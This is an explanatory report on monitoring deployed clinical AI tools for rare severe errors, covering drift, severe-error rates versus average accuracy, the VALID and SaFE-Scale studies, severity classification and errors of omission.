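# Monitoring deployed clinical AI for rare severe errors

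## Clinical AI tools and how they are checked after deployment

Clinical AI tools are computer programs that turn a patient's data into something people use in that patient's care, such as a label on a scan, a risk score, a draft note, a piece of advice, or a drug order. Hospitals have adopted them quickly. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 at least 377 health systems and providers in the United States had piloted or adopted generative tools, which write text instead of returning a score.

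Developers test clinical AI tools before release, and monitoring is the checking that continues for as long as clinicians use them. Part of monitoring concerns severe errors. A severe error is an output, or an omission from one, that could cause death, lasting injury or dangerous delay if someone acted on it. Some researchers propose that hospitals track the severe-error rate, the share of a tool's outputs that are severe errors, separately from ordinary accuracy.

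### Five kinds of tool

Clinical AI tools differ most in how much they leave to a clinician. Law firm Covington's alert *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, considers risk along two axes. The first runs from software that only provides information to software that acts autonomously, and the second measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output.

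Image-reading software labels scans. For example, it can mark a chest X-ray as normal or as needing attention. Usually, a radiologist sees the label next to the image and writes the report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers an arrangement for the United Kingdom in which the software issues the "normal" reports and no radiologist sees those images.

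Risk predictors return a score or a warning about something that has not happened yet. BEACON, used in the intensive care unit of the University Hospital of Bern, gives the unit's physicians early warnings that a patient's circulation or breathing is about to fail. Alarms clustered just after admission, when doctors are already busy at the bedside, so the hospital began to withhold all alerts from the first hour.

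A note-writing tool, or AI scribe, drafts the visit note. Clinicians at Washington University in St. Louis use one called Abridge, which the university's computing department, WashU IT, describes. The clinician runs Abridge on a phone, and it records the conversation with the patient's permission and drafts a note for the clinician to review and edit. Tools like this use a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. The same model can summarise, translate, answer questions or give advice when given written instructions, called a prompt.

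Language-model decision support tools advise clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes in detail one such tool, AI Consult, which is run by Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi. When a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the record, such as the diagnosis, and moves on, the record system sends the chart so far to an LLM. The prompt contains Penda's local context, a summary of clinical guidelines and worked examples. The LLM returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, yellow as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore, and red as a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

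The most autonomous clinical AI tools are agents, which are LLMs that run in a loop with access to other software. An agent carries out a step, reads the result and chooses the next step. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), for example, uses a test environment in which an agent gets a task and up to eight rounds to complete it. In each round it can fetch data from a health record, submit an entry such as a medication order, or finish. The test server acknowledges orders without saving them, so none reach a patient.

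Products in clinics are more cautious. Art, the assistant in Epic's health-record software, drafts medication orders from the conversation in the room for the clinician to review. Four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using the new version of the visit software in August 2026, and *Epic targets outpatient visits with new AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that five more physicians were piloting it elsewhere. Becker's Hospital Review's *Oracle Health expands clinical AI agent* describes a rival product that also drafts orders for a physician's approval. Utah is testing a more ambitious AI system, made by Doctronic, that renews existing prescriptions, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out three phases, and in the first a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. The pilot was still in that phase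 in mid-2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### Testing, monitoring and real-time checks

Testing before deployment is meant to establish whether a tool is good enough to release. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, divide it into two phases. The developer first tests the underlying model with exam-style questions and other standard tests, then tests the finished product in the workflow where people will use it. The second phase often ends in a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients' data but the people treating them do not see its output. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, classify such trials separately from monitoring of tools in live use. This distinction is useful because a silent trial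 can reveal the tool's errors on current patients but not how clinicians act on those errors.

Monitoring starts when a tool's outputs begin to influence care, and it covers the whole stream of outputs. A real-time check, such as a rule that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, examines one output before anyone acts on it. The rule may stop a bad order, but on its own it doesn't show whether bad orders are twice as common as they were in spring. Detecting that increase requires counting bad orders over time. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, where they write that staff typically cannot find lasting changes in a system by inspecting observations one at a time. In this report, a "flag" marks a single output as suspect, and an "alarm" signals that the severe-error rate has risen.

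In BEACON, Noori and colleagues reviewed the logged predictions and found that the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory results grew older, even in patients who were about to deteriorate. A doctor at the bedside would have seen only a low score each time, so this fault could be found only by examining the stream of predictions.

Some software, such as AI Consult, checks clinicians' work in real time but is also a clinical AI tool whose own advice needs monitoring. A hospital that puts a real-time check on a tool's outputs has to decide whether to count severe errors before the check, which measures the tool's own errors, or after it, which measures the errors that reach the clinician. If the hospital switches between the two counts, its reported error rate will change even if the tool and the check have not.

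### Why a tool that passed its tests can change

Drift is a change in a tool's behaviour caused by changes in patients, practice, inputs or the model itself. It can happen even if nobody changes the software. Feng and colleagues explain that models kept fixed after approval, which they call "locked", decay because they rely on correlations in their training data that later change. For example, one model estimated which emergency patients would need admission, partly from their breathing rate and how they arrived at hospital. Its performance dropped when COVID-19 altered both. Changes in practice can also reduce performance. If a hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history no longer predicts later blood pressure in the way the model learned.

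In imaging, a new scanner, a revised protocol or an update to the acquisition software changes the images the model receives, sometimes in ways a radiologist would hardly notice. The joint statement of five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, tells users to expect locked models to get worse over time for these reasons.

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that the same expectation does not carry over directly to language models. A sepsis predictor learned from one bounded population and will fit other populations less well. An LLM never learned the clinical task from any particular population, so it has no original fit that could worsen. They expect an LLM to behave differently across populations, but not in ways anyone can reliably predict, so a hospital cannot assume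 that the change will be gradual or even that it will be for the worse.

LLM tools also have more parts that people can change. The vendor may replace the model, for example. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and write in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that product updates often come unannounced. One update they knew about made the drafts shorter and reorganised them, and rheumatologists then spent fewer of their edits on cutting and rearranging. That update was an improvement, but an unannounced one could also drop something important from the drafts. Often the company selling the tool does not control the model, because it rents one from another developer. The FDA has asked manufacturers how they could detect such third-party updates, and Covington mentions contracts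 and technical controls as possible answers.

Prompts change too. During early testing at Penda, AI Consult raised too many red alerts about missing patient history, so the team chose a more lenient threshold, which it set mainly by rewriting the prompt. The same model could then give the same chart a different colour. Many LLM tools also look up documents, such as guidelines or earlier notes, and add them to the prompt before the model answers. If someone replaces a guideline in that collection, answers can change even though the model and the instructions stay the same. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues point out that users also ask a tool different questions as they gain experience with it.

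*RADE* (2026), a framework for running LLM systems safely, proposes a simple measure for catching some of this. Keep a fixed set of requests, run them through the old version and the new one, and record what type of outcome each produces: an answer, a refusal to answer, a referral to a human, an authorised action. The drift statistic is the share of requests on which the two versions differ,

D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)],

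where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x. If 15 of 500 saved requests come out differently, D is 3%, and those 15 are the ones to inspect. The measure has a large blind spot, which *RADE* acknowledges. If the old version answered "5 mg" and the new one answers "50 mg", both outcomes are answers, and D does not move.

### The basic numbers

To score outputs, a hospital needs a reference standard, which is the judgement it compares each output with, usually that of an expert panel. Panels are slow and expensive, so people look for substitutes. In radiology the substitute is often the radiologist's final report, as *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) explains. Using the report costs little because it is written anyway, but it leaves out anything the radiologist missed.

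Suppose a panel reads 1,000 AI-drafted notes and finds nothing wrong with 900 of them. The tool's average accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, is 90%. Of the 100 faulty notes, 80 contain small slips and 20 contain severe errors. The base rate of severe errors, or how common they are before any checker has looked, is 20 in 1,000 (2%).

Now the hospital runs an automated checker over the same notes. The checker flags 16 of the 20 severe errors, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also flags 49 of the other 980 notes, which count as acceptable for this purpose, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. Because severe errors are rare, 49 of the 65 flags are wrong. If only 2 notes in 1,000 had severe errors, a checker with the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false flags and one or two true ones per 1,000 notes.

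The checker may be a set of rules or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that grades the output using a written scoring guide. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer a judge from a different model family than the tool it grades. Kellogg and colleagues add that the judge also needs validation and continuing oversight, so human reviewers remain part of the process.

Panels seldom read every note. If a panel read 100 notes drawn at random and found 2 severe errors, its best estimate of the severe error rate would be 2%, but a different random sample could have given a very different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and here it runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Statisticians construct such intervals so that, over many repeated samples, at least 95% of them contain the true rate. If the panel found 20 severe errors in 1,000 notes, the estimate would still be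 2%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.2% to 3.1%.

### Error, adoption and harm

A tool can make a severe error without harming a patient, because a clinician usually decides whether to act on its output. There are therefore three separate events to count: the tool's error, the clinician acting on it, and harm to the patient.

An error counts as severe based on the harm it could cause. Raters using the scoring guide in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) assume that the user believes the response and acts on it, then rate the expected harm from none to severe. They need only the output and the facts of the case.

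A clinician adopts a tool's output by using it in the record, an order or a treatment. To detect adoption, a reviewer needs the chart as well as the output. When Penda audited an early version of AI Consult, its reviewers had the chart from before the tool ran, the tool's response, and the final chart for each case. Adopted omissions are harder to detect. If a drafted discharge summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the clinician adopts the error by signing the summary, and there is no wrong order to find.

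Patient harm, meaning injury that happened to a patient, can take weeks to appear and may have causes other than the AI tool. Noori and colleagues designed their logging system, MedLog, to allow for this delay by letting staff add outcomes to a record long after the tool produced its output. But MedLog puts clinical actions and patient outcomes in the same field, so anyone who wants to count adoption and harm separately has to sort the entries.

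The number of errors a tool makes can differ widely from the number that reach or injure patients. In a hypothetical hospital, a decision-support tool suggests 10,000 drug doses a month. In January, ten of them are ten times too high, 50 mg instead of 5 mg. Prescribers notice seven and sign the other three as orders. A pharmacist stops one of those three. Nurses give the other two, and one patient is injured.

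| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose suggestions | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Errors adopted | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Patients harmed | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In February the vendor updates the model and the errors double, but prescribers catch most of them and the pharmacy stops the rest. In March the vendor repairs the fault, but the wards are short of staff and prescribers sign eight of the ten bad doses. Judged by harm alone, February was the best month, even though the tool made the most errors then. A panel that read only the outputs could not tell January from March, even though prescribers missed most of the errors in March.

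When no clinician reviews an AI tool's output, every error goes straight into the record or the treatment, with no separate step at which someone adopts it. The hospital also loses the information it would get from clinicians disagreeing with the software. For chest X-rays that software alone reports as "normal", *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* therefore suggests that radiologists report a random selection anyway.

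## Why average accuracy can hide severe errors

Some errors do much more harm than others. If a drafted note gives the wrong date for a patient's last visit, someone loses a minute correcting it, but if it leaves out a penicillin allergy, the patient could die. Average accuracy counts each of these as one wrong output, so it can stay the same while severe errors become much more common.

Of the 1,000 drafted notes in the previous section, 900 were right, 80 had small slips and 20 had severe errors. If the vendor updated the model and a panel then found small slips in 60 of another 1,000 notes and severe errors in 40, accuracy would still be 90%, but the severe-error rate would have doubled from 2% to 4%. Two tools from different vendors could differ in the same way, and a hospital that compared them only on accuracy would not see the difference.

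The hospital could instead give severe errors more weight in the average. If one severe error counts as much as 100 slips, the weighted total rises from 2,080 to 4,060, so the change is visible. But clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether the weight should be 20 or 1,000. At a weight of 100, severe errors already make up 96% of the first total, so the hospital is more or less counting severe errors, and reporting their rate separately is simpler.

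Two models can have similar average scores and very different worst answers. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues gave eleven language models 690 medical scenarios designed to expose failures and scored each response from 0 (complete failure) to 1. GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973, but GPT-5's worst response scored 0.53 and Claude's scored 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, averaged only 0.887, but its worst response also scored 0.53. These results are weak evidence of how often each model makes severe errors, because each lowest score comes from a single response out of 690 and a different set of scenarios could have reversed the order. The researchers also work for a medical AI vendor, John Snow Labs.

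If a hospital can't infer the severe-error rate from accuracy, it has to measure that rate directly. It also has to keep measuring, because drift can change the rate after release.

### The VALID study

VALID measured average performance and severe errors on real patient records from Chris Hani Baragwanath Academic Hospital, a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, 2026) collected 539 inpatient cases, about 80% from internal medicine and the rest from paediatrics. Every case had laboratory results and at least one other investigation, such as a scan or a heart tracing.

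Pairs of specialists reviewed 300 of the cases. Each specialist read the record alone, then the two met and agreed on a diagnosis, a list of alternatives that would have been reasonable at admission, and their reasoning. Their diagnosis became the reference standard. Ten models from late 2025 received the same records, including the images, and each gave one answer per case. The researchers also scored the diagnoses that ward doctors had recorded at the time, so that they could compare the models' severe-error rates with that of care without the tool.

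Scoring everything required more than 10,000 judgements, far too many for the panels. A jury of three language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1) did the scoring instead, and the researchers averaged the three scores. The jury scored the diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety, each from 1 to 5. The safety score estimated how safe the patient would be if staff followed the diagnosis under test instead of the panel's. A score of 1 meant wrong treatment could kill or permanently injure the patient, or life-saving treatment would come critically late. A score of 2 meant major harm was probable, such as organ damage or a dangerous delay. Scores of 1 and 2 together correspond closely to severe errors.

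The table gives each model's average composite of the diagnosis, alternatives and safety scores, then the number of cases that scored below the researchers' cut-off for severe risk. The last column repeats the count after the researchers adjusted the jury's scores to match the panels'.

| | Average composite score | Low-scoring cases, jury's own scores | Low-scoring cases, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
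| GPT-5.1 | 3.35 | 29 of 288 (10%) | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.24 | 29 of 300 (10%) | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 3.22 | 33 of 298 (11%) | 3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3.19 | 28 of 287 (10%) | 0 |
| o3 | 3.19 | 33 of 290 (11%) | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.17 | 22 of 197 (11%) | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.93 | 47 of 288 (16%) | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.92 | 45 of 300 (15%) | 4 |
| o4-mini | 2.88 | 51 of 291 (18%) | 5 |
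| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2.87 | 35 of 195 (18%) | 4 |
| Ward doctors, randomly chosen cases | 2.63 | 28 of 139 (20%) | 1 |
| Ward doctors, disputed cases | 2.39 | 37 of 161 (23%) | 4 |

The jury gave every model a higher average score than the ward and rated a smaller share of the models' diagnoses as dangerous. Even so, the jury rated at least one in ten answers from the best models as dangerous. Bassett and colleagues conclude that average diagnostic scores are not enough and ask for monitoring after deployment that "tracks safety-tail frequency", their term for the severe-error rate.

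### How much the VALID rates depend on the scoring

The adjusted column looks like good news, since every rate in it is below 3%. To produce these rates, the researchers first corrected for the jury's strictness. *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, shows that the jury's scores were about one point lower than the panels' on average. The researchers calibrated the jury against 330 diagnoses that the panels had scored, using isotonic regression. For each jury score, this method finds roughly the average score that panels gave to the same diagnoses, while ensuring that a higher jury score never becomes a lower calibrated one.

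Calibration corrects the average, but it also pulls extreme scores towards the middle. Suppose the jury gave ten diagnoses a safety score of 1, and the panels gave them 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The panels' average is 2.9, so calibration changes each jury score to 2.9. The panels considered four of the ten diagnoses dangerous, but after calibration none of them falls below 2.5, the cut-off VALID used for adjusted scores.

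Something like this probably happened in VALID. Rouillard and colleagues report how often each jury model gave a much safer score to a diagnosis that the panels had scored 1 or 2. Their percentages (3.2%, 5.3% and 7.4%) match 3, 5 and 7 out of 95, which implies that the panels scored about 95 of the 330 diagnoses (29%) as dangerous. Those diagnoses came from ward doctors and 23 models, some older and weaker than the final ten, so 29% isn't the right figure for the ten. But panels would have been very unlikely to find a rate of dangerous diagnoses below 3% for all ten.

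Bassett and colleagues also used different cut-offs for the two sets of scores, 2 for the jury's own and 2.5 for the calibrated ones. They acknowledge that the second is much more stringent, equivalent to about 1.5 on the jury's original scale. The fall from 10–18% to under 3% therefore reflects both a change of scale and a stricter cut-off. It also leaves too few low scores for useful comparisons. On randomly chosen cases, the ward had a smaller share of low scores than Claude 4.1 Opus, but the counts were only 1 in 139 and 4 in 195.

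It is also unclear which score the researchers counted. They write that they counted low patient-safety scores, but the table's caption refers to the composite, which is weighted 40% for safety, 40% for diagnosis and 20% for the list of alternatives. A diagnosis that scored 1 for safety and 3 on the other two parts would have a composite of 2.2, so a cut-off of 2 would miss it even though it could kill the patient. Using the composite would also put the ward doctors at a disadvantage, because their notes often had no structured list of alternatives.

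The choice of cases probably raised the error rates. Only 139 of the 300 cases were close to a random sample. The researchers chose the other 161 because the models and the ward disagreed most about them, and every model averaged lower on these cases. The researchers had also left out cases too simple to be a useful test. A tool used for every patient on a ward would handle many more easy cases.

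Some of the models' apparent severe errors were probably the panels' mistakes. Rouillard and colleagues describe a clear example, in which a panel gave a diagnosis a low safety score for omitting tuberculosis although the diagnosis included it. The two most senior panels re-examined the 20 cases in which the models and the original panel disagreed most, with both sets of diagnoses in front of them. When the jury scored everyone against these new diagnoses, nine of the ten models scored higher than the original panels, and the models averaged 2.93 against the panels' 2.57. A combination of three models also beat the panels on such cases, according to *Multimodal large language models versus physicians for real-world inpatient diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a manuscript that the team submitted to a journal in August.

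Twenty cases chosen for extreme disagreement can't show how many of the other 280 had the same problem. Panel mistakes can also hide severe errors. If a model and a panel made the same wrong diagnosis, the model got a good safety score, and nobody would have sent the case to the senior panels because there was no disagreement.

The study's error rates would not predict those in deployment even if the scoring had been perfect. The models worked from records that the researchers had assembled after discharge, while a tool on a ward works with whatever staff have entered so far. The two Claude models returned no diagnosis for about a third of the cases, mostly because of limits on the number of images, and the researchers left those cases out of the models' scores. The safety score also assumes that staff follow every diagnosis, but in practice they would reject some of the bad ones. A hospital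 shouldn't plan around either 10–18% or 3%. The comparisons between models are more dependable than the rates themselves, because the same jury scored every model against the same panels.

### Accuracy and high-risk errors in SaFE-Scale

VALID compared different models at one point in time, but monitoring has to detect changes in one tool. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. Its method, SaFE-Scale, keeps the models and questions the same and changes the information that comes with each question.

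The RadSaFE-200 test has 200 text-only multiple-choice radiology questions. Before any model answered them, a radiologist labelled each of the 865 answer options. An option was high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. About a third of the options were high-risk. A model makes a high-risk error when it chooses a wrong answer with that label. This category is somewhat wider than severe errors, because the harm doesn't have to be lasting.

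The researchers ran 34 models that anyone can download, under six conditions. In the simplest, the prompt contained only the question and its options. Another added a short explanation that the radiologist had written to support the right answer, and a third added that explanation with one distracting sentence inserted. The other three used retrieval, in which software looks up documents for the prompt. Standard retrieval searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, once. Agentic retrieval broke the question into parts, searched for evidence on each option and wrote a report for the model to use. The last condition filled the prompt with as much retrieved text as the model could take.

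The first two columns of figures below are averages over the 34 models. The last column is calculated from them and shows the share of wrong answers that were high-risk.

| What the model saw besides the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5% | 12.0% | 45% |
| Explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 44% |
| Same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
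| Standard retrieval | 76.0% | 9.6% | 40% |
| Report from agentic retrieval | 78.1% | 10.3% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 41% |

When the models used agentic retrieval instead of standard retrieval, their accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors also rose, from 9.6% to 10.3%, so a larger share of their mistakes were dangerous. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would probably call the change an improvement.

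On 200 questions, the difference amounts to only about four more right answers and one or two more high-risk errors per model. Wind and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive and did not test whether they could be due to chance. Averaging over 34 models helps less than it would if each had a separate report, because every model was given the same agentic report for a given question, and one misleading report could cause errors in many of them. The labels are uncertain too. When a second radiologist independently labelled all the options, the two radiologists agreed on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. With different labels, a gap of 0.7 percentage points could easily disappear or reverse.

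The gap was larger for what the researchers call dangerous overconfidence. They asked each model the same question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and counted an error as dangerously overconfident if the model very consistently chose the same risky option. The rate was 5.7% with standard retrieval and 8.0% with agentic retrieval. Such errors are especially hard to catch by asking the model twice, because it usually repeats its answer.

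The distracting sentence raised the overall error rate from 5.9% to 7.5%, an increase of about a quarter. High-risk errors rose by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%, so the mix of errors hardly changed. The increase in errors looks small when it is reported as a fall in accuracy from 94.1% to 92.5%.

These rates would not carry over to a clinic. The models had to choose from a list and couldn't hedge or ask for another scan. The supporting explanations came from someone who already knew the answer, so Wind and colleagues treat that condition as an upper limit on what good evidence could achieve, which no real retrieval system would reach. The experiment does show that the high-risk error rate can change even when the model stays the same.

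### Errors that cluster in a few kinds of case

The high-risk errors in SaFE-Scale were also concentrated in a few questions. When the 34 models were given only the question, more than half of them made a high-risk error on each of 15 questions out of 200. All 34 got one of these questions wrong, and 33 of them chose a high-risk option. Together, the 15 questions accounted for about 46% of all high-risk errors in that condition.

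If a deployed tool's errors cluster in the same way, its severe-error rate will depend heavily on which patients it is used for. Suppose a tool makes a severe error in half of the cases of one unusual kind and in 0.5% of all others. If the unusual cases make up 1% of the total, the overall severe-error rate is about 1%. If a new referral clinic raises their share to 3%, the rate doubles to about 2%, with no change to the tool. Accuracy would fall by about one percentage point if nothing else changed.

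Breaking results down by kind of case can reveal such clusters, but a difference between models isn't always dangerous. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could identify missing protective drugs in 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. For two classes of drug, all four models found at least 97% of the omissions. For a third class, the researchers set a rule that the models should suggest starting the drug in 20 patients with kidney failure. One model followed the rule in 85% of these cases, another in 55%, and the other two in only 10%.

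An overall average would have obscured that difference. But the guideline makes no recommendation about starting the drug in such patients, and the models that didn't recommend it gave reasons, such as the risk of dangerously high potassium. Yeh and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting lower adherence to their rule as lower safety. Someone with clinical knowledge still has to decide which differences are severe errors.

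### Whether the average might be enough

VALID's own results provide a good objection to this argument. The six models with the highest averages had low-scoring rates of 10% or 11%, while the four with the lowest averages had rates of 15% to 18%, so a hospital choosing by average alone would have picked one of the safer models. SaFE-Scale also supports this objection for large changes in accuracy, since giving the models the supporting explanation improved accuracy and reduced high-risk errors in all 34.

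Part of the pattern in VALID comes from how the composite average is calculated, because the safety score makes up 40% of it. If the researchers counted low composite scores, as their caption suggests, the calculation explains even more of the pattern. Average accuracy is still useful for choosing between tools, because a tool that is much more accurate than another will usually make fewer severe errors too.

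Average accuracy is a less convincing guide to severe errors in monitoring, where changes are often small and the question is what has happened to one tool. The average was little help among VALID's six best models. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had nearly identical rates of low-scoring answers, even though their averages were 3.19 and 3.35. No one could have worked out from an average of 3.35 that about one answer in ten would score as dangerous.

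Chance variation is a further reason to count severe errors separately. Suppose a panel reads 1,000 notes in spring and 1,000 in autumn. In spring, 100 are wrong, including 5 severe errors. In autumn, 110 are wrong, and all ten extra errors are severe, bringing the severe total to 15. Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 89%. If the tool had not changed, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time, so nobody would investigate. Chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 5 against 15 only about 4% of the time. The same ten extra errors are harder to detect in the accuracy figure because it combines them with about a hundred ordinary mistakes.

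### Severe errors that the tool prevents

Another objection is that a count of the tool's severe errors leaves out the ones it prevents. In VALID, the ward doctors' diagnoses were scored as dangerous more often than any model's, at least before calibration. A hospital that rejected a model because 10% of its answers were dangerous might therefore be relying on diagnoses that are dangerous more often.

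Suppose that clinicians working alone make 30 severe errors in every 1,000 visits. With a decision-support tool, they avoid 12 of those errors but accept 4 new ones that the tool introduces, so the total falls to 22. A hospital that looked only at the tool's errors might switch it off, and the total would go back up to 30. The decision to use a tool should therefore depend on how many severe errors occur with and without it, not only on the ones it introduces.

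The hospital still has reason to count the severe errors that clinicians accept from the tool. If an update doubles these errors from 4 to 8 per 1,000 visits, the total rises to 26. That is still lower than the 30 in unaided care, so a comparison with unaided care would show that the tool was worth having. It would not show that the update had introduced a fault that the vendor might be able to fix.

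The errors a tool prevents are also harder to measure than the errors it makes. The hospital needs to know what clinicians would have done without the tool, which usually means comparing visits with and without it, as researchers did in Penda's Kenyan clinics. Once every clinician has the tool, the hospital has no comparison group, but it can still check a sample of the tool's outputs for errors every month.

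## Defining a severe error and recording what is needed to judge it

Two reviewers who check the same outputs will report the same severe-error rate only if they define "severe" the same way. The definition given earlier depends on what an error "could" cause, but almost any error could kill someone in an unlucky enough chain of events. Reviewers therefore need to know how likely the harm has to be, and what to assume about whether someone would notice the error before it causes harm.

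### Four questions about each error

Reviewers can ask what injury an error could lead to, how likely that injury is if a clinician relies on the output, whether treatment could reverse it, and whether someone would probably catch the error before it causes harm. They should record the four answers separately, because a single score hides which answers they disagree about.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated the likelihood and severity of harm separately when they audited an early version of AI Consult, the tool in Penda's Kenyan clinics. In 547 of 1,469 visits, they found a safety concern in the notes the clinician wrote before using the tool. They rated the possible harm as severe or life-threatening in 137 visits (9% of the total), and they considered harm guaranteed in 42 visits (3%). A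 definition of severe error that ignored likelihood would therefore give a rate at least three times as high as one that required certainty.

Whether someone would catch an error depends on the hospital as well as the output. In the earlier drug-dose example, prescribers missed far more of the bad doses in March than in January because the wards were short of staff. If reviewers gave lower severity ratings to errors that someone would probably catch, the same overdose could be rated minor in January and severe in March. It is better to record whether someone would probably catch the error but leave that out of the severity rating.

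### Turning medication-error categories into severity levels

Reviewers also need levels of injury to choose from. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP, 2022) publishes an index with nine categories of medication error in four groups. The last column below shows one way a hospital could adapt them to AI outputs.

| Category | What happened | NCC MERP's group | Level for an AI output |
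|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error | No error | Not used |
| B | The error did not reach the patient | Error, no harm | Not used |
| C | The error reached the patient without harm | Error, no harm | Minor |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm | Minor |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment | Error, harm | Moderate |
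| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or prolonged one | Error, harm | Moderate |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm | Severe |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Error, harm | Severe |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | Error, death | Severe |

The index classifies errors by what happened to the patient, but a reviewer of AI outputs has to judge what could happen. A tenfold overdose belongs in category B if a pharmacist stops it and in category I if it contributes to a death. For an AI output, the reviewer assumes that a clinician relied on it and chooses the worst category that could plausibly follow, so categories A and B do not apply. The index has no category for delays, so the reviewer rates the injury that the delay could cause.

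Category F is the hardest to place. A patient who bleeds, spends a week in hospital and recovers fully has suffered temporary harm, but many clinicians would call the error severe. A hospital could reasonably count F as severe or not, as long as it records its choice. Other boundaries are unclear too. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), which tested the index on 27 scenarios, notes that people could interpret some categories as substantially similar.

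Changing the severity threshold can greatly change the number of errors counted as severe. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Davis, asked physicians to rate errors in their own AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5, where 5 meant a risk of serious and imminent harm. Across 356 notes, 7 errors scored 5, 23 scored at least 4, and 59 scored at least 3. Similar mistakes fell on different sides of the threshold of 4. A false statement that a patient was on methadone scored 3, while a false statement that a patient had diabetes scored 4.

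### Errors of omission

An error of commission puts something harmful into an output, and an error of omission leaves out something the patient needs. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, give the example of a patient who had a dangerous reaction to an immunotherapy infusion but wants to continue treatment. One model recommended going ahead with the next infusion, which is an error of commission. If a model gave sensible advice about blood tests but didn't mention stopping the infusions, that would be an error of omission, and the patient could have the same reaction.

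Omissions are easy to miss because every sentence in the output can be true. To find one, the reviewer has to read the source material and know what should have been included, and LLM judges are also weak at this. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, by Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues (2026), describes a test under way in Brescia, Italy, of one way to find omissions. The researchers record the conversation in which a doctor explains the discharge to the patient, and software compares the transcript with the written discharge report and lists possible omissions.

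The definition must specify which missing information counts. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians whether a draft left out anything they would have included. The physicians found such omissions in 64 of the 356 notes (18%), but rated only 7 of them 4 or 5. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* uses a much narrower definition, under which the missing information must be clinically important, present in the source and necessary for safe care. Many of the 64 omissions would probably not have met this definition.

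A hospital that counted only errors of commission could also mistake a worse tool for a better one. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, longer AI-drafted notes had fewer omissions but more errors of commission. If a vendor shortened its notes, errors of commission might fall while omissions rose. Omissions are also more common than errors of commission in some studies. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. The omission rate was 3.45%, and the rate of invented content was 1.47%.

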